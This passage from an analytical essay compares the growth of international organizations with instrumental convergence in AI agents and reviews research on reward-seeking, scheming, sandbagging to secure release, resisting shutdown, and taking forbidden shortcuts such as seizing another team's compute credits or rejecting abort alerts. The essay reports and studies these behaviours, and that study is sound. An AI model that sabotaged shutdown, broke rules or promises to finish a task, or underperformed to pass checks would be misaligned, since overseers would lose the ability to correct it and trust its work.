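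Member states can also want an organization to grow for reasons unrelated to its work. *The Patronage Function of Dysfunctional International Organizations* (2018) proposes patronage as one reason states keep paying for costly bodies that work badly. If governments value an organization for the posts it can give their supporters, its growth comes from political demand, even though somebody gains privately.

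### Who started the climate work

*The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (Liu 2026) comes closer to the decisions. It analyzed 630,500 job advertisements from 234 organizations between 2007 and 2024. Liu used a language model to sort the advertisements by subject and measure the share of each organization's advertised work that concerned climate and the environment. Liu treated the member with the largest economy as the organization's main sponsor.

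During the negotiations for the 2015 Paris climate agreement, some governments began to mention climate more often in their UN speeches. Organizations whose main sponsor was one of these governments moved into climate work, even though it was outside their core mission. Organizations whose main sponsor showed little new interest in climate did not change significantly.

Donald Trump's election in November 2016 allowed a test in the opposite direction, because the main sponsor's interest fell while the climate problem remained. Over the next year, the climate share at US-dominated development bodies fell by 26.14 percentage points relative to bodies with other main sponsors. Among all US-dominated bodies it fell by 8.61 points, which was not statistically significant. The larger figure should be treated with some caution because environmental work made up less than a quarter of advertised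 work overall throughout the period. Both figures measure how organizations divided their hiring, so they don't show whether any organization grew or shrank.

Liu concluded from interviews that the expansions came from senior officials who anticipated what the main sponsor would want, although the evidence so far looks like political demand. The 14 interviewees, half of whom had held senior posts, had worked at 11 of these organizations. According to two former senior IMF officials, the Fund's leaders "need to look for other things to do" when there is no financial crisis. At the ILO, a senior official reportedly saw climate as the organization's future. If donors were directing the change through their funding, money they reserved for climate work should have predicted more of it in the following years, but it did not.

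Sponsors sometimes objected. In 2023, a US Treasury official said the IMF should not be an expert on climate, even though the US president supported international action on climate. Yet officials could not take on whatever work they liked. At the Caribbean Development Bank, staff and many member states wanted more lending to private business, but the idea made little progress because Canada wasn't interested.

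Because officials acted without waiting for a request, an investigator who compared requests with grants, or who looked only at who acted first, would miss the sponsor's influence. The expansions apparently needed both an interested sponsor and officials willing to guess what it wanted.

The officials' motives remain unclear. Liu thinks they wanted secure careers and a part in important work, both private benefits. But an official who took on climate work to keep the IMF running until the next financial crisis would be means-seeking, and would also talk about staying relevant.

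### A calculation

One can combine the evidence by giving each explanation the same starting weight, estimating how probable each finding would be if that explanation were the main cause of growth, and multiplying the weight by those probabilities. The probabilities in the three middle columns below are rough judgments, not results from the studies.

| Main cause | Staff outgrew membership | Growth slowed after 1985 | Climate work followed the main sponsor, without reserved money first | Product | Result |
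|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means-seeking | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.045 | 13% |
| Private payoff | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.126 | 38% |
| Political demand | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.160 | 48% |
| Selection | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 1% |

(Each result is the product divided by the sum of all four products, 0.335.)

The first finding does little to distinguish between means-seeking, private payoff and political demand, partly because it depends on how the analysis treats time. The slowdown favors political demand, since sponsors changed their minds in the 1980s and officials' motives probably stayed the same. The climate finding favors private payoff, because officials who want security have reason to court the main sponsor before it asks, and to drop a subject when that sponsor loses interest. Officials devoted to the climate would have tried to continue their work on it after 2016.

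The least certain estimate is the 0.4 for climate work under political demand. It is fairly low because one would expect a sponsor that wanted climate work to pay for it. But Dreher and Lang describe many studies in which powerful states steer the IMF and the World Bank informally, and requests made by telephone don't appear in the funding data. If sponsors usually communicate that way, 0.7 would be more reasonable, and political demand would rise to 62%. If sponsors nearly always pay first, 0.2 would be better, and political demand would fall to 31%, behind private payoff at 49%. The two explanations are equally likely when the estimate is about 0.32, so which one ranks first depends on this uncertain value.

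One could also object that the climate finding is about tasks rather than staff numbers, and mostly covers a later period. Leaving it out gives political demand 50%, private payoff 26%, means-seeking 19% and selection 5%.

### Causes that need each other

The 48% is the probability that political demand was the main cause, not the share of new staff it produced. Often the growth can't be divided into such shares. Suppose, as in the earlier budget model, that officials want 100 and the sponsor will pay no more than 60. The sponsor then raises its ceiling to 80, and the budget grows by 20. The budget would not have grown if the sponsor had kept its ceiling at 60, or if the officials had wanted only 60. Each cause was necessary for all of the growth, so their contributions add up to 200%.

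The contributions can also add up to zero. Suppose a treaty requires a health agency to open an office in every member state, and its director would have opened them all anyway. Removing either cause alone would leave the number of offices the same, so neither appears to have contributed anything.

It is more useful to ask what would happen if one cause changed. If the officials wanted 70 staff instead of 100, raising the ceiling from 60 to 80 would add only 10. A government deciding whether to raise the ceiling therefore needs to know what the officials want, even though its own decision would start the growth.

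Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022), in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, looked for such combinations in 16 UN institutions. By agency slack they mean officials acting against their member states' wishes, not spare money in a budget. They found that slack arose when staffing rules favored the officials, who also had either wide access to outside groups or extensive powers and a vague mission. Favorable staffing rules were close to necessary for slack, but not enough alone.

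The calculation can include a fifth, combined explanation, in which officials want to expand and sponsors decide how far they can. If all five explanations start with equal weight, and each of the three findings has a probability of 0.7 under the combined one, it ends with 51% and political demand with 24%. The combined explanation deserves some suspicion, because it is easy to design a combination that fits findings one has already seen. But even if it starts with half the weight of each of the others, it ends with 34%, slightly more than political demand. It does not settle whether the officials wanted to expand for the mission or for themselves.

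### Common errors

The most common error is probably to treat the explanations as mutually exclusive. Someone may learn that the US wanted a smaller UNESCO and conclude that UNESCO's officials didn't want to expand, or hear IMF officials talk about staying relevant and conclude that the sponsor didn't matter.

It is easy to count one finding several times without noticing. The slowdown after 1985, the smaller staffs under Republican presidents and the decline of UNESCO largely reflect the same change in US policy during the 1980s, so they are not three separate pieces of evidence for political demand. In the table, the slowdown has a probability of 0.8 under political demand and 0.3 under private payoff, a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. Counting it three times would raise the ratio to about 19. Similarly, the elasticities of 1.28 and 1.36 come from the same organizations and should count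 as one finding.

People also put too much trust in stated reasons. allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres made that claim in October 2026 while presenting a budget 1.2% smaller than the year before. The head of the UN could say the same in almost any year, so the statement is little evidence of need. IANS's *US seeks $1 billion UN budget cut, 4,000 posts* (2026) reports that the US, which was pressing for a cut of more than $1 billion, said it wanted the UN to do less and do it better. A government that only wanted to save money could have said that too. The IMF officials' remark about looking for other things to do is more informative because it doesn't flatter the Fund, and people seldom invent unflattering reasons for their own organization's behavior.

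Even an official budget request can mislead. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that Guterres had proposed cutting the 2026 budget by 15%, and that member states cut it by only about 7%. Members were billions of dollars behind on their payments, so the proposal probably reflected how much cash he expected more than how large he wanted the UN to be. The gap between the two cuts is therefore weak evidence that members wanted a larger UN than he did.

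## What each explanation implies for AI agents

Means-seeking was probably not the main cause of growth in international organizations. How much this matters for AI depends on what each explanation of that growth corresponds to in an AI agent.

### Pursuit of the mission

An organization that grew as a means to its mission is a real example of the mechanism behind instrumental convergence. An AI agent that has a goal and can work out what would help it achieve that goal could gather resources for the same reason.

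Some organizations stop growing once they achieve their goal. Freedom to Marry, for example, closed after it won its campaign for same-sex marriage. If AI agents resemble organizations like this, an agent with a goal it can complete might gather the resources it needs and then stop, while one told to promote public health could always find a use for more resources. A campaign against one disease is therefore a poor guide to how an agent with an open-ended goal would behave. Organizations also consist of people, whose scruples and outside loyalties limit what they will do for the mission. An AI agent may or may not have anything similar.

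### Private payoffs and their counterparts

An AI agent has no salary or career, so if an agency grew because its managers wanted promotion, we can learn little from its growth about what an AI agent would do.

The agency's growth adds little to what we already knew, even if its managers were themselves agents gathering resources as a means to their goals. Niskanen argued that a larger budget brings more of almost everything an official might want, which is close to an argument for instrumental convergence among officials. But we already knew that people seek money and status, and they may simply have an appetite for both, as they do for knowledge.

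Training could give an AI agent a goal similar to the official's interest in career advancement. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts at tasks, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model might come to pursue the score itself, which is called reward-seeking. Its goal would then differ from that of its developers, who want working code, much as a head librarian who wants a raise has a different goal from the townspeople who want a good library.

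A reward-seeker would gather resources if they raised its score, but it might have only a short-term use for them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several types, including one that seeks reward only on the current training episode, meaning one attempt at a task. Such a model has little obvious use for resources that last beyond the task. It is also unclear how often training produces reward-seekers. vigji (2026) could not reproduce, in the open model Olmo 3, an effect that Apollo Research and OpenAI had found elsewhere (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*).

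An AI agent could also copy human motives. Language models first learn by predicting huge amounts of text, most of it written by people. According to the persona selection model, which Anthropic put forward in February 2026, a model's behavior depends on the personas, or characters, it has learned to simulate. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes these personas as sitting between what the model reads and what it writes. A model could simulate a devoted librarian or an ambitious manager, and if it simulates the manager, it might try to enlarge its department even though it has no salary to gain.

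Discussions of AI in a model's training text also seem to affect how well its behavior matches what people want. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found this effect, and found that later training weakens it without removing it. If models copy motives from their training text in the same way, studies of why managers expand their organizations are more relevant to AI than they first appear. But the motives people write about may differ from the ones those studies measured.

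### People who hand over power

An organization can grow through political demand even if nobody in it is ambitious. Similarly, an AI system's role can grow because people decide to give it more to do. Tarsney thinks people will likely choose to build systems that act more like agents, because a system that can carry out complex plans on its own can replace human labor and could be extremely valuable. A company that gives such a system a budget and authority to sign contracts increases the system's power, whatever the system's goals are.

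The evidence from organizations is fairly strong here, since sponsors' wishes best explain when the Air Force, ICE and many international bodies grew. This evidence is also somewhat reassuring, because the sponsors who enlarged an agency could usually shrink it.

There are two reasons for caution. Agencies sometimes help create the demand for their work, and an AI system that advises people on what to delegate to it could do the same. When people loosen an agent's limits, the result also depends on the agent's own goals, just as a higher budget ceiling has little effect on an agency whose officials don't want more money.

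### Selection during training

Selection can spread behavior that gains influence even if nobody planned it. In AI training, it can do this within a single model.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) showed in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that the Price equation, used earlier to split changes in the average size of organizations, also describes this process. Here the population is a model's possible responses. A response's fitness, w, is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before the step, and z is how strongly the response shows some trait.

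Suppose an agent asks for extra permissions in 20% of its attempts at a task. Its developers reward only finished tasks, but attempts with extra permissions finish more often. Training therefore multiplies the probability of those attempts by 1.5 and the probability of the others by 0.875, so the agent now asks in 30% of its attempts. The covariance of w and z is 0.3 − 0.2, or 10 percentage points, which accounts for the entire change. The equation's other term is zero because an attempt that asks for permissions does so whichever version of the model produces it.

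Soubki and colleagues use the term "hitchhiker" for a trait that spreads in this way without the reward targeting it. In one experiment they trained a small language model on arithmetic questions with four answer choices. Each question came with a suggested answer from "another person", but the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the model eventually followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Agreeing had often coincided with being correct, so training had strengthened both. A model that was better at arithmetic would presumably have relied less on the suggestions.

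Selection therefore explains more about an AI agent than about an organization. It can explain why one AI agent gathers resources, because the agent's own possible actions compete with one another, but it could not explain why one library hired nine more people. The earlier reasons for doubting that selection shapes organizations much don't apply to AI training, because the arithmetic experiment scored 12,800 responses over 100 training steps, and each step built on the one before. So weak selection among agencies is little reason to expect the same in training.

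Selection can also favor good behavior. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning aimed at beneficial traits improved models' results on dozens of tests of aligned behavior, including tests in areas the training didn't cover.

### Different motives with the same reward

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) examines which motivations this kind of selection would favor. In this model, many "cognitive patterns" compete for influence over an AI's behavior. These patterns are computations inside the AI that affect its actions. A pattern gains influence if it causes behavior that leads training to strengthen it. A motivation is a pattern that favors actions based on a prediction that they will bring about a particular result. The paper uses the word "motivation" to predict behavior, without claiming that anything inside the AI resembles a human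 motive.

One example is a coding agent that is rewarded for passing tests and for pleasing another AI model that judges its work. An agent that only wanted to write correct code would miss some of the reward, since some tests contain errors. An agent with any of three other kinds of motivation could earn all of it.

| Motivation | Why it earns full reward | Likely behavior after release |
|---|---|---|
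| Fitness-seeker | It wants reward, or something closely tied to it, such as influence over the released AI's behavior | It probably continues to do what training would favor |
| Schemer | It wants something that it can get only after release, such as as many paperclips as possible in the long run | It seeks long-term power |
| Kludge | It has several narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing the judge, which together earn full reward | It depends on the drives, and may be much the same as in training |

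Like the three agencies that all chose a budget of 100, these AIs would look identical until something changed. For example, developers could offer a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, while an AI that wanted lasting influence would refuse, because its developers would probably retrain it if it accepted.

The reward-seeker resembles an official who works for a raise. The schemer is closest to a means-seeking organization because it seeks influence as a means to its goal, although its developers did not choose that goal. A kludge may behave like an organization whose habits happened to work.

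An AI's tendency to gather resources could therefore have different origins. It may have learned to gather them in coding tasks because that raised its reward, or it may seek long-term power for a goal it will pursue after release. Thorstad describes a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. It kept gathering keys that no longer served their original purpose, much as an agency might keep hiring after its work is done.

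The three motivations can earn equal reward without being equally likely. Many long-term goals would lead to scheming, which is a reason to expect schemers. But a schemer has to work out that earning reward now will help it later, and training may favor AIs that skip this step. A schemer that only ever needs to earn reward might even lose this unused reasoning and become a reward-seeker.

Developers' checks before release also select among AIs, since they can remove those that misbehave during tests. A competent schemer has good reason to pass these checks, because it needs to be released. If developers can't recognize schemers, their checks may favor the AIs that most resemble means-seeking organizations.

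The variety of training may matter too. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose training has 1,000 rounds. If they all use one kind of task, both reward-seeking and a habit suited to that task can gain strength in every round. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, reward-seeking can still gain strength in every round, but each specialized habit can do so in only 10.

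In a simpler model from *Physics of RL*, a March 2026 blog post, reward-seeking could likewise start out rare and still dominate if training was varied enough. But a commenter on the post pointed out that arithmetic is probably useful across many environments too. Varied training could therefore also strengthen ordinary skills that no one would worry about.

Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to produce AIs that earn the maximum reward. Many current AIs probably finish training without using some tricks that would have raised their reward, because they never tried them. If early accidents like these largely determine what an AI learns, Mallen and Shlegeris's model will not predict its motives well.

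### From useful means to catastrophe

Even a clear case of means-seeking by an organization would support only part of the worry about AI. Thorstad separates three claims:

- *Goal Realization*: certain means would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those means.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

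Most people pursue money to some degree, but very few pursue control over everyone else.

Organizations are most useful as evidence for Goal Pursuit. It is already fairly clear that resources are useful, and a means-seeking agency is an example of something with a goal that sought resources for that reason. But an agency that asks a legislature for money and accepts the answer is no evidence for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. A company that broke the law to expand, because expansion served its mission, would be somewhat better evidence, though its conduct would still fall far short of threatening humanity.

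Thorstad argues that the catastrophic claim requires AI agents with very distorted values. They would have to care far too little about people losing power, or care so much about something else that it outweighed the harm. He accepts that training can produce unintended goals, but says no known example comes close to this level of distortion, and many come from very simple systems.

He also asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumors to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. This is some evidence that the model understands what people want, but weak evidence of how a powerful agent would act, because the model, like the senior executives in Dolan's survey, lost nothing by giving an acceptable answer, and a scheming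 model would give the same one.

Tarsney partially defends the thesis. He observes that Thorstad and other critics have mainly found gaps in the arguments for it and have not given a general argument against it.

A small example shows roughly how his argument works. Suppose there are three outcomes, A, B and C. One door leads only to A, and another leads to a choice between B and C. If an agent is equally likely to prefer any of the three, it will take the second door two thirds of the time, because its favorite is B or C that often. But if one door offers A or B and the other offers B or C, we can't predict its choice without knowing more about its goals. The armed services that gave up money for freedom from oversight faced a choice a little like this second one, since it is hard to say whether the money or the freedom would have given them more power.

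A door that offers all three outcomes is at least as good as any other, whatever the agent wants. This is roughly why Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute power. Organizations hardly ever have such a chance, so their behavior is mainly evidence about situations where the thesis predicts least. He is unsure how much weight to give the wider argument for catastrophe, partly because training AI agents not to seek power may turn out to be easy.

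### How far a belief should move

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Goal Pursuit is true, and then learns that a particular agency has grown. They think growth would be 95% likely if Goal Pursuit is true and 85% likely if it is false, since payoffs, demand and selection also make organizations grow. Their belief should rise to

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85) = 0.53

A completion test can provide more evidence. Suppose the agency finishes a large project and has an estimated 60% chance of releasing the staff if Goal Pursuit is true and a 20% chance if it is false. These probabilities are illustrative.

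| What the agency does | Probability if Goal Pursuit is true | Probability if it is false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| It grows | 95% | 85% | 53% |
| It releases the staff when the project ends | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| It keeps the staff when the project ends | 40% | 80% | 33% |

Ten growing agencies would also raise the belief to about 75% if each were independent evidence. But many agencies have the same sponsor, and people who use organizations as evidence tend to mention the ones that grew. One good test may therefore be worth more than a long list of growing organizations.

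The person should usually change their belief about AI agents by less than this. If they think there is only a 50% chance that organizations are a useful guide to AI, the release of the staff should raise their belief about AI agents from 50% to about 63%, halfway between 50% and 75%.

### Other routes to power

Something caused the agency's growth, so ruling out means-seeking makes the other explanations more likely. The same reasoning doesn't apply when the explanations are treated as routes by which AI systems might gain power in the future, because several of those routes could happen, or none.

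Suppose someone estimates a 30% chance that AI agents will gain dangerous power as a means to their goals, 10% that they will do so through reward-seeking or copied ambition, 40% that people will hand it to them, and 20% that selection will produce influence-gaining behavior without a plan. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.70

Suppose this person discovers that most of the organizations they had in mind grew because legislatures wanted them to, and lowers the 30% to 20%. The total falls only to 65%, and it would still be 57% if they ruled out the means-seeking route completely. The discovery gives them no reason to lower the other three estimates, and it may be a reason to raise the 40%.

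The routes may not be fully independent. An agent that wanted power to achieve its goals would have reason to behave in ways that training favors and to encourage people to delegate more to it. Strong evidence that AI agents don't seek power as a means would then make the other routes slightly less likely too. Learning that a ministry grew because voters wanted more services doesn't provide such evidence.

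## Running the tests on AI agents

An experimenter can change one possible cause of an AI agent's behavior and keep everything else the same, which nobody can do with an organization. The Korean War, for example, changed the US Air Force's work and its sponsor's wishes at the same time. With an AI agent, an experimenter can start the same model in the same simulated office hundreds of times, change only whether extra computing power would help with the task, and count how often the model takes it.

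Most of the tests for organizations have a rough counterpart. (The grader in the table is whatever program or model scores an AI's attempts during training.)

| Explanation | Test on an organization | Counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Means-seeking | Check whether managers expand only where it helps the mission | Make the extra resources useless for the task |
| Means-seeking | Watch what happens once the mission is complete | Ask the agent to shut down after it has finished |
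| Political demand | Find out what the sponsor asked for or allowed | Change what the instructions permit, or make them clearer |
| Private payoff | Change what managers gain and keep the work the same | Change what the agent believes its grader rewards |
| Selection | Follow every organization in a group over time | Compare saved copies of a model from different stages of training |

Experimenters also choose which situations to study, and this can mislead them much as studying only surviving organizations does. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the first versions of its test environments typically produced no misconduct, so the researchers had to modify them until some appeared. Suppose a researcher keeps adjusting a scenario that includes a threat to the AI until the AI misbehaves, and then removes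 the threat. Misconduct will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because the researcher stopped at a version with an unusually high rate. The study's researchers reduced this problem by testing their adjustments on randomly chosen combinations of conditions and models.

### Usefulness and permission

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) built seven tasks of the kind a remote office assistant might do, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team was about to run out of cloud computing credits. The agent could reduce the team's usage and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts included using an account with a larger quota and interfering with the controls that would shut down a machine.

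Ten models attempted each task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the state of the files and services afterwards, so the main results didn't depend on what the agents said about their reasons. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Wiedermann-Möller and his coauthors call all of these shortcuts instrumental behavior, although some are not standard examples of gathering resources or avoiding shutdown.

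| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline (shortcut forbidden but useful, official route open) | 4 |
| Baseline with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline with a vague policy instead of a clear ban | 14 |
| Baseline with success described as critical | 4 |
| Baseline with success described as critical and existential | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
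| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

(The study gives most of these results as differences between conditions. The counts follow from those differences and the total of 86.)

Making a permitted shortcut useless lowered the rate by 7.6 percentage points, from 17 runs to 1. An agent that wanted credits for their own sake would have taken them anyway, so this is good evidence that the agents used the permitted shortcut because it helped with the task. It is not evidence that they would break a rule for the same reason, since a permitted shortcut is an allowed way of doing the task.

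Permission raised the rate by 6.2 points, from 4 runs to 17. The effects of usefulness and permission depended on each other, like the officials' wishes and the sponsor's ceiling in the earlier budget example. Of the 17 cases, 16 disappeared without usefulness and 13 disappeared without permission. These add up to 29 because some cases needed both. No condition had a shortcut that was both forbidden and useless, so we can't tell how many of the 4 baseline cases were means to the task and how many were mistakes.

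Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the number of shortcuts from 4 to 37. The agents seem to have preferred the official route when it worked. An AI-assisted review of the transcripts confirmed 83 of the 86 cases as shortcuts taken for the sake of the task, and in 74 of these the agent had tried the official route first. But the agents took no shortcut in 173 of the 210 blocked runs, and usually left the task unfinished. When both were 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took another team's credits and said that finance would reconcile the transfer later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped. The size of the increase from blocking depends on how the tasks were built, because the blocked tasks had to give agents some way around the blockage.

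Describing success as critical did not change the results. In the earlier budget model, an official who cares more about the mission chooses a larger budget, so one might expect higher stakes to make a means-seeking agent take more shortcuts. But the experiment had only four cases in each condition and could easily have missed a modest effect. A sentence in a prompt also may not change how much an agent cares about the result.

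The average of 5.1% describes few of the models well. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 supplied none. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 of the cases. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, the same three tasks and a blocked official route, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 in each of three variations: a prompt that reminded them of the policy, a prompt that stated the specific rule, and an option to finish by reporting the blockage. If the models had cared only about solving the underlying problem, the option to report the blockage should have made little difference. They may have been trying to finish the task in whatever way would be accepted.

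### Taking more than the task needs

Usefulness had less influence in a larger experiment. Järviniemi and his coauthors independently varied 12 features of 11 environments and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. They measured how often a model did something that people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended replacing it. One feature was whether this misconduct would achieve its intended result. Varying it had only small effects, which they treat as some evidence that models are not strongly driven by consequences.

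Means-seeking agents should show a large effect here if they notice whether their actions will work. The agents in this experiment may not have noticed, because the environments often discussed threats to the AI over several paragraphs but gave subtler clues about whether an action would succeed. The result is therefore a reason not to generalize from the 17 permitted shortcuts, but those shortcuts still count as evidence.

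UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* found larger effects from giving the model a goal and from telling it that the people around it had different aims. Each changed the rate of misconduct by a factor of roughly 1.5. Instructions to avoid actions people would disapprove of, or to act independently, also had large effects. About half of the explained variation came from features that instrumental convergence suggests should matter, such as threats and conflicting goals. A different list of features would probably have changed that share.

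Other experiments have found agents taking more than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested agents that could choose between tools with different levels of access. Many used a more powerful tool when a weaker one was enough, or switched to a more powerful one after the weaker one failed temporarily. This is a version of the cheaper-means test. Means-seeking is a poor explanation for the unnecessary access if the agent knew the weaker tool would work. It is a better explanation for the switch after a failure, because the agent then had some reason to doubt the weaker tool.

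*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that moved around a grid and sometimes needed a key to open a door on the way to its destination. The agent handled these tasks reliably. But when the experimenters removed the door, which made the key useless, the key still influenced where the agent went, much as in Thorstad's example of an agent that kept collecting keys.

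### Shutdown and misread instructions

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research reported that some AI models sabotaged their own shutdown. The models were working through a series of math problems when they learned that asking for the next problem would cause the machine to shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes results for thirteen models. The three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. This looks like the resistance to shutdown that Omohundro expected of a chess robot.

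Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda proposed a simpler explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They suggested that the user had asked for two incompatible things and the models didn't know which was more important. They tested this by changing the instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment, running each version 1,000 times.

| Version | Runs in which the model accepted shutdown at once |
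|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown beforehand | 7% |
| Told beforehand to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Told that complying matters more than the math problems | 100% |
| Also told that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the problems are finished | 100% |

(The definition was strict. A model that looked around its files before complying counted as a failure.)

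OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions. Palisade's own attempts to clarify the instructions had not completely removed the resistance. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their environment, it worked less well than their own, so the result depends a good deal on the exact wording.

The last row is the completion test. A model that valued survival for its own sake would have as much reason to resist shutdown after finishing the problems as before, so the result counts against that explanation. The result is consistent with means-seeking, because a model that avoids shutdown only to finish its problems should comply once they are done. A model that simply follows instructions should also comply.

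In the comments on the post, one reader argued that a model that resists shutdown to finish a task is following the logic of instrumental convergence, and that clear instructions only outweigh this reasoning. One of the researchers replied that staying on to finish a particular task is different from a general tendency toward self-preservation, for which the experiment gave no additional evidence. The reader saw no real difference, since a model that thought harder would apply the same reasoning to more tasks. On both views, the original resistance was partly means-seeking. The two disagree about how far it would spread to other goals, which an experiment with one task can't settle.

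The version with clear priorities is more informative about strength. A model whose only goal was to solve the math problems would have resisted shutdown anyway, so these models gave the user's instructions more weight than solving the problems. However, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that the models in Schlatter's study could not have caused significant harm by resisting, and that many of the results for the less capable models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

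Gerson Kroiz, Aditya Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, offer five rules based on more than 20 environments they had built:

- The behavior should have several plausible causes, or none that is obvious.
- It should not be something that training is already known to produce, such as ordinary honesty.
- The instructions should have only one clear meaning.
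- The environment should not suggest the bad action and a reason for it.
- The situation should resemble real work.

The shutdown experiment broke the rule about clear instructions. An experimenter can check for this problem by clarifying the instructions and seeing whether the behavior disappears. Kroiz and colleagues did this in a scenario where the developers would not release a model that scored above 50% on an arithmetic test. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, as if to protect its chance of release, but its reasoning often treated a low score as what the user wanted. Under two clearer versions of the instructions, the rate fell to 6.5% and 4.2%. A similar change reduced o3's rate from 31.6% to zero.

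This is strong evidence that confusion contributed, though perhaps not that it was the whole cause. The clearer versions also made the consequences of a high score harder to notice or believe, so they may have removed some of the motive along with the confusion.

Confusion can also look like a desire for power. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models on maintenance tasks on a simulated Linux computer, with 2,800 runs in all across four conditions. An AI judge looked for actions that increased a model's resources or influence beyond what the task needed. After correction for the judge's false alarms, the rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to about 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini was probably confused in some of these cases, because it could see the names of later tasks and sometimes started on them without waiting for instructions.

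Two of the four conditions included a threat to terminate the model if it completed too few tasks. The threat on its own didn't raise the average rate, which was 1% with the threat and 2% without it, before correction. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat, but by returning to tasks it had failed earlier and openly saying why. To check that the judge could recognize power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues told a model to seek power, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. The judge may still have missed subtler cases, since power-seeking is easy to spot when a model has been told to do it.

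These rates leave out refusals to stop. During some tasks, the experimenters sent an alert telling the model to abandon its work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Both models' responses expressed doubt that the alert was genuine, which is a sensible reason to refuse but also a convenient one for an agent inclined to continue. Experimenters could separate these explanations by sending an equally doubtful message telling the agent to work longer, which an agent that refuses because of possible forgery should also reject.

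### What the grader rewards

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, but that OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other learned the reverse.

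Changing only the belief about the grader would have been less informative, because a model that wanted to please its users might have assumed that they shared the grader's preference. The grader and the leaders had opposite preferences, so the model had to choose between them.

Højmark and his coauthors tested two checkpoints, or saved copies, from OpenAI's training of o3. Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then could not finish a programming task without it.

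| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader rewards completion | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If the models had followed the leaders, the differences would have gone the other way. The late checkpoint followed the grader much more closely than the early one did. A second test, which involved falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

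In separate tests of programming style, sensitivity to the grader grew during training, while the results of conflicts between users, leaders and European law changed comparatively little. This counts against the possibility that the late checkpoint was simply better at learning from documents, since a better learner should have responded more strongly to all of them. Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on three models that they had trained to please a known party, and it mostly identified the right party.

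This is the closest counterpart to changing a manager's pay while the work stays the same, and it gives good evidence of reward-seeking in these checkpoints. But they came from a run without safety training, so the released o3 may behave differently. Also, vigji could not reproduce this effect in Olmo 3. The test doesn't show why a model follows its grader, since both the fitness-seeker and the schemer in the behavioral selection model would do so.

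Breaking a promise is also different from gathering resources. To test whether a payoff causes an agent to gather resources, the documents could describe a grader that rewards using as little computing power as possible, and developers who want the best result however much computing power it takes. A reward-seeking agent should then use less computing power.

### Checkpoints and selection

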